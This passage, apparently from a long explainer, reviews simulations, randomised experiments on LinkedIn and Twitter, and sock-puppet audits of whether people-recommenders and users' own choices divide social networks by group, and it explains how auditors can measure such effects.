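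These complete splits depend on users dropping ties, since adding ties cannot split a network. Modellers assume that users drop old ties as they add new ones on the grounds that people have limited attention, and the assumption also keeps the number of ties constant. But someone who accepts a suggestion on LinkedIn does not have to remove an existing contact. There, the recorded network could stay connected while the groups stop seeing each other's posts, because posts from new contacts take up feed space that would otherwise go to old ones.

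### When researchers measure

*Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a network that keeps growing while the recommender runs. New users arrive, meet strangers, and then meet friends of those strangers. The network has two equal groups, and at the start about 60% of each group's ties are internal. One recommender suggests random friends of friends, and another suggests people with similar traits. Users accept half of all suggestions, whoever they come from.

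Suggesting friends of friends lowered homophily, and suggesting similar people raised it. Both effects faded only gradually after the researchers switched the recommender off, because newcomers continued to meet people through ties it had made. When the researchers blocked newcomers from using those ties, the network returned to its natural course faster. On a real platform, traces of a discontinued recommender could therefore persist in ties that it never suggested.

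Suggesting friends of friends initially distributed ties more equally among users, but in the long run the distribution became less equal than it would have been without the recommender. The reversal came mostly after the suggestions stopped, when users who had received them formed a shrinking, well-connected minority among newcomers who had not. Whether the recommender appears to reduce or increase inequality therefore depends on when researchers measure it.

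Zhang and colleagues also checked how well common research methods would recover the true effects. A before-and-after comparison estimated the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering (how often a person's contacts know each other) at roughly twice its true size. For suggestions of similar people, it got the direction of the effect wrong because clustering was already changing for other reasons. Simulated experiments that gave the recommender to only part of the network overstated how much suggestions of similar people raised homophily and understated how much friend-of-friend suggestions lowered it. These errors remained after the researchers corrected for users in the two arms influencing one another.

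### Separation without a people recommender

Users can also separate by cutting ties. Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On the Inevitability of Online Echo Chambers*, used a model with only social influence and unfriending to study when segregated clusters form. *Polarized information ecosystems can reorganize social networks* models people who cut ties after sharing a story that they later judge unimportant. If news outlets cover the same topic differently, the simulated network sorts politically even though nobody knows anyone else's politics. Consistent with this prediction, Twitter users in more polarised information environments lost ties across ideological lines faster than expected by chance.

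Törnberg, in *PLoS ONE*, likewise argues that echo chambers can form when people who fit in badly leave, and found that users of one Reddit forum were more likely to leave if their language was further from the community's norm. An audit limited to suggestions of new contacts would miss these processes. The number of ties may also matter. Petrova (2026), in *A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division*, reports on a model in which a society splits into camps once people have more than a certain number of close ties.

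More recent simulations use language models to play the users. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated 500 users with profiles drawn from a US election survey, who could post, repost and follow one another over 10,000 steps. The platform did not recommend accounts to follow. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five widely reposted ones from other accounts.

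The average E-I index across five runs was −0.84, meaning about 92% of follows stayed within a political group. Replacing popular posts with recent ones did not reduce this separation. Showing users more posts from political opponents and hiding biographies when users chose whom to follow each had little effect. The most successful intervention, which promoted posts with signs of empathy and reasoning, moved the average to −0.74, a value that one of the five unmodified runs also reached. If real people behaved like these simulated users, platforms would have less power over who follows whom than their critics suppose.

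There is reason to doubt that simulated users form ties as real people do. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper titled *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily*. A language model may treat a Democrat as someone who follows only Democrats because that is the stereotype in its training data. In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users were more likely to form and keep ties with others whose writing had a similarly gendered style, even though the simulation had no explicit gender variable. Larooij and Törnberg obtained the same broad patterns with two other language models, but models trained on similar text could easily have the same bias.

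In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) simulated two kinds of recommendation among LLM agents, one suggesting new ties and the other showing users extra posts from people they had no tie to. With either kind, opinions became on average more spread out and more extreme than with no recommender, by up to 0.12 on scales from 0 to 1. The simulation measured opinions rather than who formed ties with whom, and its users accepted every suggested tie.

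### From simulated platforms to real ones

A simulation can show that something is possible, such as a recommender favouring one group without any data on groups. It can also show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, such as whether users discriminate among friends of friends. According to the same literature review, Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalisation increases polarisation depends largely on how the modeller assumes people form opinions.

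The relevant assumptions are harder to see in simulations that use language models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses echo chambers as a test case and varies details that a researcher might choose without much thought, including which users have the most connections and how many posts the feed recommends. An echo chamber that appears only under some of these choices is weak evidence about people or platforms.

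Simulations can be improved by starting from real data, but they still don't show what a platform's own recommender does. *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization* (Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet, 2021) applied well-known recommendation methods to real Twitter networks and found that different methods could drive polarisation or mitigate it. The recommenders and the changes in opinion were simulated. Finding out which effect a platform's own recommender has requires observing it, as auditors of Twitter have done with test accounts.

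### Deliberate restrictions that look even-handed

An operator who wanted to separate people by opinion could give more weight to similar opinions when suggesting contacts. In Dantas Franco and colleagues' model, this can be enough to split the network. The operator could also use visibility restrictions. In *Shaping Opinions in Social Networks with Shadow Banning*, Chen and Zaman (2023) used the structure of real social networks to simulate a platform that restricts visibility to change opinions. The restrictions could shift opinion in a chosen direction, and could increase or decrease polarisation. Even when the restrictions were meant to move opinion one way, their overall pattern could appear neutral.

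Chen and Zaman studied opinions rather than the formation of ties, and they showed that such manipulation is possible without showing that any platform practises it. An operator would also have to estimate how real users respond, which a simulation takes as given. But their result exposes a weakness in an obvious test for engineered isolation, which is to count the restricted accounts in each group and look for an imbalance. Equal counts are weak evidence that a platform is even-handed, because hiding an account that almost nobody reads changes little, while hiding one with a large audience in the other group may remove much of the contact between the two.

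Unequal numbers of restrictions across groups do not prove intent, since members of one group may have broken a neutral rule more often. A more informative measure is how much the restrictions reduced exposure between the groups. To calculate this, an auditor needs to know who would otherwise have seen the restricted posts, which a list of restricted accounts does not show.

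## Randomised experiments on how ties form

Random assignment provides a comparison that is missing from a network observed only after its ties have formed. If users are split into two groups at random, the groups will on average have the same tastes, friends and habits, so any later difference between their ties must come from what the experiment varied or from chance.

An experiment can isolate either exposure or choice. Testing exposure requires changing what a recommender shows to a random subset of users, which normally only the platform can do. Outside researchers can test choice by creating accounts that differ only in the group they appear to belong to, and having each account try to connect with a random set of users. A few hundred attempts would show whether users prefer their own group. Scripted test accounts, by contrast, only record what a platform shows them.

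### LinkedIn's tests of "People You May Know"

Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of its people recommender. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), by Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn and four co-authors, analysed the results afterwards. Members in the experiments formed about 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs, though most of these would presumably have happened under any version.

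The researchers wanted to test the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1973 argument that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work because they move in different circles. LinkedIn's recommender combined models that predicted whether a member would send an invitation, whether the other person would accept it, and how much the two would then interact. LinkedIn's engineers adjusted these models, their weights and their input data. The number of shared contacts was one of the most important inputs, so the adjustments gave some members more suggestions of people with whom they shared many contacts, and others more suggestions of people with whom they shared few.

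Rajkumar and colleagues measured the strength of a potential tie between members i and j as

strength = M / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ − M − 2)

where M is the number of contacts they share and D is the number each has in total. If Ana has ten contacts, Ben has twelve, and Carla is the only one they share, the strength is 1/19, or about 0.05. A tie counted as weak if its strength was below the median on LinkedIn before the experiment.

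Some of the versions tested in 2019 led members to form more weak ties than the control version did, and others led them to form fewer. One version reduced the number of weak ties but left the total number of new ties about the same, so anyone who judged the recommender by growth alone would have missed the change.

The new ties also affected who found work. The researchers credited a tie with a job move if a member joined a contact's company at least a year after the contact did and at least a year after the two connected. The chance that a new tie led to a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. When the researchers measured tie strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. Ordinary correlations in the same data suggested instead that strong ties helped more. People looking for work build different networks from people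 who are not, and random assignment removed that difference.

The article reports that an ethics board at MIT approved the study, but it mentions no notice to members about the tests. A member would have seen an ordinary panel of suggestions, with no sign that other people's panels were skewed the opposite way. Sinan Aral, a co-author, told MIT News in *The power of weak ties in gaining new employment* that the study shows one of LinkedIn's algorithms can affect employment patterns. The experiment also shows that an operator can change who meets whom on a very large scale, in a way members could hardly detect from their own screens.

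The tests are not evidence that LinkedIn wanted to isolate anyone. Some variants suggested more weak ties and others fewer, and the published results concern jobs, not ties between political, racial or religious groups. Weak ties are not the same as ties across groups, though the two probably overlap because people from different groups tend to share fewer contacts. An operator who wanted fewer ties between two communities could make the same kind of adjustment, and it would look like routine product testing.

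### Recommenders at IBM and Twitter

An experiment at IBM came closer to measuring separation between groups. In 2010, Daly and colleagues compared four recommenders on SocialBlue, the company's internal social network. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) report in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* that the researchers divided users into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from only one algorithm. One recommender suggested friends of friends, and others matched people by content. According to Zhang and colleagues, the recommenders reduced group homophily.

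This is useful evidence because it comes from real users, who were free to ignore suggestions, and it is consistent with the theoretical finding that a recommender need not deepen a divide. But everyone on SocialBlue worked for the same company, which gave them a reason to connect across group lines that members of rival political parties may lack. *Beyond Personalization* reports that the choice of algorithm also affected the structure of the network, for example how far particular users served as bridges between others. Users accepted friend-of-friend suggestions most often, but the resulting ties had the least activity, so a count of new ties can overstate how much contact a recommender has created.

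*An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019) describes an experiment in which Twitter randomly varied how similar the accounts it suggested to new users were to one another. All the suggestions came from its standard personalised candidates. Among users who followed all 20 suggestions, the differences significantly changed how varied their networks were. Among those who followed 30 accounts, some suggested and some they had found themselves, networks hardly differed between versions. The authors acknowledge that people who accept every suggestion are unusual, and grouping users by their behaviour after random assignment weakens the comparison. Still, users who look for people themselves can evidently reduce a recommender's effect on their networks.

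### Follows from strangers of either party

Outsiders cannot change whom Twitter suggests, but they can follow people and see who follows back. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues created eight accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary people and differed only in which party they supported and how strongly. They found users who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, estimated each user's party from the news sites they linked to, and randomly assigned 842 of these users to be followed by one of the accounts.

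Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party. The gap was 9.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 13.5), which implies follow-back rates of very roughly 14% and 5%. Democrats and Republicans showed about the same preference, and how strongly the account supported its party made no clear difference. Neither the recommender nor shared schools or neighbourhoods could have caused the gap, because the experiment randomly assigned which stranger approached each user.

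A larger experiment in early 2023 added a politically neutral account. Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, found that users followed back human-looking accounts from their own party 8 points more often than neutral ones, and accounts from the other party 10 points less often. Favouring one's own party and avoiding the other therefore contributed about equally to the gap. For accounts that openly identified themselves as bots, the gap between own-party and other-party accounts was only about 5 points, compared with 18 for human-looking accounts. Users were apparently responding mostly to the person behind the account rather than to the news it would bring into their feeds.

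Blocking an account is a firmer way to refuse a tie than ignoring it. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) counted blocks as well as follows in two further experiments. In one, users were about 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own. In the other, they were about four times as likely to block an account from the other party as a neutral one. Democrats blocked Republican accounts more than Republicans blocked Democratic ones, possibly because of what the Republican accounts had shared.

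Blocking matters to an auditor because one user's choice removes the opportunity for two people to meet on the platform. If Ana blocks Ben, his posts never appear in her timeline and he cannot see hers. If members of two groups block each other thousands of times, an auditor who later compares what the groups see could mistake the blocks for a visibility restriction by the platform.

### A benchmark for choice

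These experiments offer a rough answer to how much separation people's own choices would produce if exposure were even.

| Experiment | Users | Gap in follow-back rate, own party minus other party |
|---|---|---|
| Mosleh and colleagues, published 2021 | 842 | 9.3 points |
| Mosleh and colleagues, early 2023, human-looking accounts only | about 1,500 | 17.9 points |
| Martel and colleagues, first experiment | about 2,000 | 4.8 points |
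| Martel and colleagues, second experiment | about 4,000 | 12.7 points |

The gaps differ almost fourfold, but the formula for in-group ties uses the ratio of the acceptance rates, which may vary less. That ratio was nearly 3 in the 2021 experiment and about 3.8 in Martel and colleagues' second experiment. In the latter, users were 1.47 times as likely to follow back their own party's account as the neutral one, a difference of 5.5 percentage points, which implies follow-back rates of about 17% for their own party, 12% for the neutral account and 4.5% for the other party.

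If two parties were equal in size and users saw members of both equally often, ratios of 3 and 3.8 would make 75% and 79% of new ties in-group. Choice alone could account for a political divide of that size. If an auditor instead found that 90% of new ties were in-group, the odds would be 9 to 1. Dividing by 3 or 3.8 gives exposure odds of 3 or about 2.4, so 70% to 75% of the people users saw would have belonged to their own party. Something besides choice would have to explain that imbalance in exposure, but the calculation does not identify the cause.

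The benchmark should not be relied on for much more than this. Everyone in these field experiments had shown an interest in political news, and less political users may care less about party. In a separate survey, Martel and colleagues asked 606 Twitter users to imagine that one of the accounts had followed them. Respondents were only about 1.3 times as likely to say they would follow back their own party's account as the other party's. That estimate is imprecise, and people may not act as they say they would, but if the ratio were 1.3, choice alone would make only 57% of ties in-group.

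Following back also differs from accepting a platform's suggestion, because a stranger who follows a user has already shown an interest in them. The figures describe American party politics on Twitter before 2024. Martel and colleagues cite a similar result from Brazil, but an auditor who suspects a platform of separating castes or religious communities would have to measure users' preferences about caste or religion afresh. Even those preferences may not be entirely organic, since years of selective exposure could have helped to form them.

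### What a shared contact adds

Triadic closure could arise because people like to befriend their friends' friends, or because people who share a contact are similar and keep meeting anyway. *The invisible handshake* (Mosleh, Eckles and Rand, 2025) describes a Twitter experiment that separated these explanations.

The researchers' human-looking accounts followed ordinary users, and some of them, such as Carla, followed back. The researchers then looked for people who followed Carla but had no link to the research account, such as Ana. When the account followed Ana, she could visit its profile and see that Carla followed it. For a randomly chosen control group, the researchers first removed the tie with Carla by briefly blocking and unblocking her. In other control conditions, a different research account with no tie to Carla followed Ana. In every condition, Ana was equally similar to Carla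 and a research account followed her, so only the visible shared contact changed.

When a stranger's profile showed a shared contact, users were 35% more likely to follow the stranger back, so a 10% chance would become 13.5%. The effect was larger when the user had interacted more with the shared contact. Mosleh, Eckles and Rand report in *Tendencies toward triadic closure* that the effect was substantially smaller than earlier observational studies would suggest. Much of the triadic closure in real networks therefore seems to come from similarity and repeated opportunities to meet.

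An auditor can use the 35% to estimate roughly how much the cue could contribute to a divide. In an extreme case, every in-group candidate shares one contact with the user, no out-group candidate does, and users are otherwise indifferent to groups. The acceptance ratio would then be 1.35, and if users were shown both groups equally often, 57% of new ties would be in-group. Several shared contacts, or closer ones, might have a greater effect. But a recommender that finds candidates through shared contacts probably separates groups more by selecting who appears on the list than by making the people on it more attractive.

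The experiment also makes choice harder to separate from opportunity, because the platform decides whether to show the cue. Twitter's "Who to Follow" panel named shared contacts beneath its suggestions. If the effect carries over from follow-backs to suggestions, an operator could lower the acceptance rate of cross-group suggestions by about a quarter by omitting the names from those suggestions alone, without removing any accounts from the panel. An auditor who checked only which accounts appeared there would miss the change.

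### When one user's assignment changes another's ties

A standard randomised comparison assumes that one person's assignment does not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and experiments on ties are especially prone to it because every tie involves two people.

Suppose half of users get a new recommender that leads each of them to send two requests across group lines, while the other half keep the old one and send one each. Everyone accepts, and requests go equally to both halves. Each user then receives 1.5 requests on average, so users with the new recommender end up with 3.5 cross-group ties and the others with 2.5, a difference of one. If the platform gave everyone the new recommender, each user would have four such ties, compared with two under the old one, so the experiment would have found only half the true effect.

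Rajkumar and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only ties that a member initiated from a suggestion, which in the example gives the correct comparison of two against one. They also checked that members given different versions of the recommender received similar numbers of requests. They argued that LinkedIn had enough members to replace any candidate whom someone else had already connected with, and that new ties fed into the recommender too slowly to change other people's suggestions during the test. These conditions help an experiment measure a recommender's immediate effect, but they exclude the feedback loop through which a small bias could grow into a large divide. A short test can therefore find little separation even when the recommender causes a great deal over several years.

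In the 2023 experiment, the outside researchers had each research account block every user assigned to the other accounts, so that Twitter's recommender could not suggest the account to those users. They also recorded each follow-back and then removed it, because later users might otherwise have responded to the account's growing number of followers or to a contact they shared with it.

### Short trials without consent

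Removing the ties kept the experiment clean but made it impossible to learn whether they would have lasted. A follow-back takes one click and may lead to years of contact or to none. Twitter also cut the trials short by limiting the accounts. The 2021 experiment was planned to reach 6,000 users over 14 days, but Twitter stopped the accounts from following anyone else after two days. In 2023 the researchers reached 3,013 of a planned 4,000 users before Twitter limited the accounts again. Twitter may have done this because a new account that follows hundreds of strangers looks like spam, and not to hide anything.

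Long follow-up was easier for LinkedIn because it already held its members' later job histories. Even so, its 2019 tests were too recent for the researchers to study job moves, which took more than a year to appear under their definition. For those tests, they instead used job applications over the following three months.

The people in the partisanship experiments did not know they were taking part. An ethics committee at MIT waived informed consent for both the 2021 and the 2023 experiment. Asking for consent would have revealed that the friendly stranger was a research account, and users might then have behaved differently. The burden on each person was small, but the method relies on deception, which limits how far outsiders can reasonably extend it. For example, creating false friendships lasting months would be much harder to justify than a single follow.

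### Why outsiders cannot randomise suggestions

A platform computes its suggestions on its own servers, from data that outsiders do not have. Researchers can ask volunteers to install software that hides the suggestion panel for a random half of them, which would test how the panel as a whole affects their ties. This experiment would not show what a different recommender would have suggested, or what happens when a whole population uses it. Researchers can also randomise a setting that the platform already offers, as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's two feeds, but only to compare alternatives the company has built. Without randomisation, they can look for an abrupt change on a known date, as Su and colleagues did with Twitter's launch of "Who to Follow" in 2010.

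Advertising is perhaps the nearest substitute, because an outsider can pay to show an account to randomly chosen users. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Ashkinaze and colleagues ran ads on X in an experiment with 28,582 users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The ads asked them to follow a health institution or a health influencer instead, and their follow networks did not change. This is weak evidence of how much X's recommender affects whom people follow, since people may ignore an advertisement but still accept a personalised suggestion that names a friend.

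Outsiders have more control at events. *Micro-Structural Foundations of Network Inequality* (De Vaan and Wang, 2019) reports a field experiment at professional conferences that made opportunities to meet contacts of contacts highly visible to some attendees and obscured them for others. Among attendees who saw little of these opportunities, the usual tendency of well-connected people to become even better connected almost disappeared.

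## Test accounts run by auditors

A test account, or sock puppet, is an account that auditors create and run by a fixed script to see what the platform shows it. Auditors need these accounts because platforms tailor recommendations to each user's activity (*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, 2025), so there is no single list of suggestions to inspect.

Unlike a real user, a test account responds to suggestions by a rule that the auditor sets. If the script accepts every suggestion, the acceptance rates a_in and a_out both equal 1, and the formula for the in-group share of ties reduces to

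S = p

When a test account accepts every suggestion, its network directly shows the share of in-group people among the people suggested to it, which real users' networks cannot show. However, the result holds only for a user who accepts everyone. Accepted suggestions affect later ones, so a choosier user would soon see different people.

### Designing the accounts and the script

An audit starts with accounts that are alike in every respect but one. To test whether a platform treats two political groups differently, an auditor might give all the accounts the same age, location and login times, and vary only their apparent politics. Getting the platform to pick up that difference can take some work. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) found that accounts that only watched partisan videos did not end up with clearly partisan feeds.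 They then had each account search for five partisan channels, matched across the two sides by type and number of followers, and watch ten videos from each channel every day for three days.

Yan and Wu checked that this had worked by collecting the videos TikTok recommended to each account. They did not play the videos, since that could have changed later recommendations. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, some after extra training. Without such a check, an auditor could conclude that a platform treats two groups alike when the platform had never told them apart.

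All the accounts then follow the same script, so differences in behaviour cannot explain differences in what they see. Auditors also have to keep one run from affecting the next. For this reason, *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube from inside Kyrgyzstan, used each test account only once.

The auditor also needs a comparison condition, such as an account with no history, an account from the other group, or the same account's chronological feed. The choice affects what the audit finds, because a feed could be more partisan than its chronological version but no more partisan than what a centrist sees, or the reverse.

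### Measuring noise and keeping records

Recommenders contain some randomness, so even identical accounts see different things. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* by running two accounts with the same settings and behaviour at the same time. On a scale where 100% means two videos have exactly the same hashtags, the average similarity between the two accounts' videos was only 10%, compared with about 20% for videos within a single account's feed. An earlier study they were trying to reproduce had found 35% similarity between feeds. If an auditor's left-leaning and right-leaning TikTok accounts saw mostly different videos, that would therefore be very weak evidence that their politics caused the difference.

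The auditor has to show that accounts from different groups differ more than accounts from the same group do. Yan and Wu did this by ranking every pair of accounts by how much their comment sections differed and calculating

R = (r_B − r_W) / (N(N − 1) / 4)

where r_B is the average rank of pairs from different groups, r_W is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and N is the number of accounts. An R near 0 means that group makes no difference, and an R of 1 means that every cross-group pair differs more than any same-group pair.

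Comment sections are one place where strangers come across each other. On 65 TikTok videos about the 2024 US election, Yan and Wu found that R was close to 0 for which comments appeared in the top ten, but exceeded 0.25 for the order of those comments on more than a quarter of the videos. TikTok showed left-leaning and right-leaning accounts nearly the same people, but on some videos it placed different people first.

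Throughout each run, the script logs everything the platform shows, including what the account ignores. Auditors should also confirm that the platform registered what their accounts did. Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used TikTok only through its website. An audit run through the website could therefore find that following people has no effect on recommendations only because TikTok never recorded the follows.

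A platform might treat accounts it recognises as tests differently from real users, so to keep their results realistic, researchers often conceal that their accounts are fake, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025).

### Twitter's "Who to Follow" in autumn 2022

Most audits with test accounts concern feeds, videos or search results. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, instead ran what they describe as the first audit of Twitter's people recommender on the live platform. They picked five US Senate races that forecasters expected to be close. For each of the ten Democratic and Republican candidates, they created two accounts that at first followed only that candidate. All 20 accounts had blank profiles, and none of them posted or liked anything. The two accounts in each pair found new people to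 follow in different ways:

- One followed everyone in the "Who to Follow" panel on its home page, apart from paid promotions. It logged in twice a day and added four to six contacts each time.
- The other ignored the panel. Twice a day it collected the 200 latest tweets from the accounts it followed, then picked six of the people they had retweeted. The choice was random, but people with more retweets had a higher chance.

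The researchers also sampled 100 recent followers of each candidate. Some of these accounts disappeared or became private, which left 928 real users for comparison. Each test account stopped adding contacts once it followed as many people as the median real follower of its candidate. This took between three and eight weeks.

Duskin and colleagues classified each contact by the accounts it retweeted about the election. A contact counted as left-leaning or right-leaning if at least 80% of those retweets were of influential accounts on one side, and as neutral otherwise.

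| | Grown by "Who to Follow" | Grown by following retweeted accounts | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning contacts, Republican-seeded | 19.6% | 78.9% | 42.5% |
| Left-leaning contacts, Democrat-seeded | 40.5% | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Density, Republican-seeded | 0.19 | 0.13 | not measured |
| Density, Democrat-seeded | 0.18 | 0.07 | not measured |

Accounts that accepted Twitter's suggestions ended up with fewer contacts from their starting party than either comparison group, and the gap was much larger for Republicans. The suggestions therefore did not confine these accounts to their own party. This is the most direct evidence available on whether a major system for recommending people confined users in this way.

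Neither comparison group shows what would have happened without Twitter's influence. People retweet political allies far more than opponents, so an account that follows whomever its contacts retweet will probably drift towards one side. The real followers chose their contacts, but some had probably used "Who to Follow" for years.

The paper gives the Republican-seeded recommender accounts an average E-I index of 0.61, where a positive value means more external than internal ties. This value matches the percentages only if every contact who is not right-leaning counts as external, including neutral ones: (80.4 − 19.6) / 100 = 0.61. The index therefore doesn't show how many ties crossed party lines. Many of these contacts may have had little to do with politics. They had a median of about 232,000 followers, compared with 29,000 for the contacts of accounts that followed retweets. An auditor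 who wants to know whether Republicans meet Democrats should count neutral contacts separately. Some cross-party contact did occur, since two of the Republican-seeded accounts ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning people.

### Dense networks that were politically mixed

Researchers use "echo chamber" in a structural sense, for a tight cluster of accounts that mostly follow one another, and in an ideological sense, for a set of contacts who mostly agree. The two did not coincide in this audit, though many studies treat a tight cluster as evidence of shared opinions.

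Density is the share of possible ties among an account's contacts that exist. Duskin and colleagues removed the test account's own follows before calculating it, because the experiment had created them. The recommended networks were denser than the retweet-based ones for both parties, and their members were more likely to follow each other back. But their members were also more politically varied. Measuring structure alone would have missed this and made "Who to Follow" appear to build echo chambers.

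Reliance on shared contacts is a plausible explanation, and it also produced tight clusters in simulations. The recommended accounts also followed far more people, with a median of roughly 7,000 to 9,000, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 for the retweeted accounts. Accounts that follow thousands of others are more likely to follow each other by chance, which probably explains some of the extra density.

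To show that a platform is keeping a group apart, an auditor has to establish who is in a dense cluster, not only that the cluster exists.

### What four or five accounts per group can show

With so few accounts, the audit could detect large and consistent differences but not small ones. If the way an account found contacts made no difference, either account in a pair would be equally likely to end up with more right-leaning contacts. The chance that all five Republican pairs would differ in the predicted direction would then be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. With four pairs it would be about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. This test ignores the size of the differences, so the 59-point difference among Republican-seeded accounts is stronger evidence than these probabilities suggest.

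The result for Democrats is much weaker. Twitter suspended one of the 20 accounts, which left only four complete networks in the Democrat-seeded recommender group. That group differed from the retweet group by 11 points, but in a group of four, a single account 40 points away from the others moves the average by ten. Duskin and colleagues report that two Democrat-seeded accounts finished with few left-leaning contacts, and suggest that chance choices early on may explain such cases. Starting every account with one contact makes this more likely, because the first few people an account follows have a large effect on later suggestions.

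Duskin and colleagues also write that their results describe the recommender's outcomes and cannot show why Twitter designed it as it did. The mix of contacts could have been a goal or a side effect of optimising for engagement. Nor can a test account distinguish a hidden rule from a shortage of candidates. Accounts that began with a Republican had contacts that were only 19.6% right-leaning, while those that began with a Democrat had contacts that were 40.5% left-leaning. Someone could cite this gap as evidence that Twitter was hiding conservatives in 2022, but it would also appear if Twitter had fewer popular right-leaning accounts to suggest.

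The findings describe Twitter as it was before it became X, changed its recommendation systems and restricted the data access that the researchers relied on. By the time they published, nobody could repeat the study in the same form.

The accounts also recorded their feeds that November. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 18 of them, scoring each post's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Switching to the algorithmic feed moved the average score about 0.12 to the right, while having right-leaning rather than left-leaning contacts moved it by 1.54. Whom an account followed therefore mattered far more than how Twitter ranked posts, so a recommender that influences whom people follow could strongly affect what they later see.

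### Strangers' posts on X during the 2024 election

Posts from people the user does not follow are hard to audit because there is no chronological version to compare them with. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) solved this by creating politically balanced accounts for comparison.

Researchers ran 120 accounts on X for about seven weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, in four groups of 30. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts each followed ten news outlets and four political figures or party accounts from their own side. Balanced accounts followed outlets and candidates from both sides, and neutral accounts followed nobody. The researchers checked each account's feed four times a day without responding to anything, and collected 9.79 million posts. In the three groups that followed anyone, 56% to 62% of posts came from accounts they didn't follow.

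Ye and colleagues measured how often each author appeared per thousand posts, with more weight for posts near the top of the feed. They then compared partisan accounts with balanced ones. For left-leaning accounts, the amplification of an author is

amplification = (E_left + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1

where E is the author's weighted number of appearances per thousand posts. An author who scores 5 in left-leaning feeds and 3 in balanced ones has an amplification of 6/4 − 1, or 50%.

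Left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts both saw more of the authors who agreed with them and less of those who did not. Among the most-recommended authors whom X amplified, the average increase was 37% for left-leaning test accounts and 30% for right-leaning ones. The test accounts never liked or clicked on anything, so following 14 political accounts was enough to produce this pattern.

The neutral accounts had shown X no political preference, yet among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the gap was smaller, at 31% to 21%. The accounts' own preferences cannot explain this skew. X may have intended it, but a ranker that predicts engagement would also have favoured right-leaning posts automatically if they were attracting more engagement at the time.

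This evidence is more about who gets an audience than about who meets whom. The accounts Ye and colleagues name mostly belong to politicians, commentators and celebrities, and the measure is poorly suited to ordinary users. If a famous account scored 9 in balanced feeds and X removed it entirely from left-leaning ones, its amplification would be −90%. If Ben scored 0.1 and X removed him entirely, his amplification would be only −9%, because 1 is added to each side of the ratio. A platform could therefore hide thousands of people like Ben from the other group without any of their individual figures standing out. To detect that, an auditor would have to add up exposure over the whole group before calculating the ratio.

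### Testing the method on a simulated platform

Auditors have to decide how many people their accounts follow and how far they scroll, often without knowing what real users do. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) tested how much these decisions affect the results. They trained models to predict likes and retweets, using 16.7 million post views that volunteers had donated through a browser extension. They then built two feeds for each of 6,363 real French Twitter accounts, one ranked by predicted engagement and one chronological. Because they had built the platform themselves, they could run the same audit with different settings and see how its conclusion changed.

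One of their measures was how old posts were when a user saw them.

| Audit setting | Median age, chronological feed | Median age, engagement feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts follow 10 to 100 people | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Accounts follow as many people as real users do | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours | 5.8 |
| Sessions of 10 posts | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours | 10.8 |
| Sessions of 50 posts | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours | 4.1 |

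The ranking algorithm was the same in every row. An auditor whose accounts followed few people would have concluded that it made posts somewhat older, while one with realistic accounts would have found that it made them nearly six times as old. The difference comes almost entirely from the chronological feed, which always has fresh posts at the top for someone who follows 1,000 people but not for someone who follows 30.

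Short sessions, by contrast, exaggerate how much engagement ranking reduces the variety of authors. An audit of only the first ten posts would have found a 40% reduction, compared with 30% for sessions of realistic length. The median session among the volunteers was 30 posts.

The choice of measure can reverse an audit's conclusion. Under engagement ranking, simulated users on the far left saw posts by members of parliament from the far-left party LFI 34% more often, but 10% fewer of these users saw any such posts. An auditor could truthfully report either that the algorithm increased these politicians' exposure or that it reduced their audience.

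Averages across users were also misleading. Over the whole population, the simulated algorithm appeared to favour the right, showing posts by far-right members of parliament 70% more often than the chronological feed did. When the researchers divided users by their politics, however, the algorithm mostly favoured politicians each user already agreed with. This pattern is closer to by-product separation than to a preference for one party.

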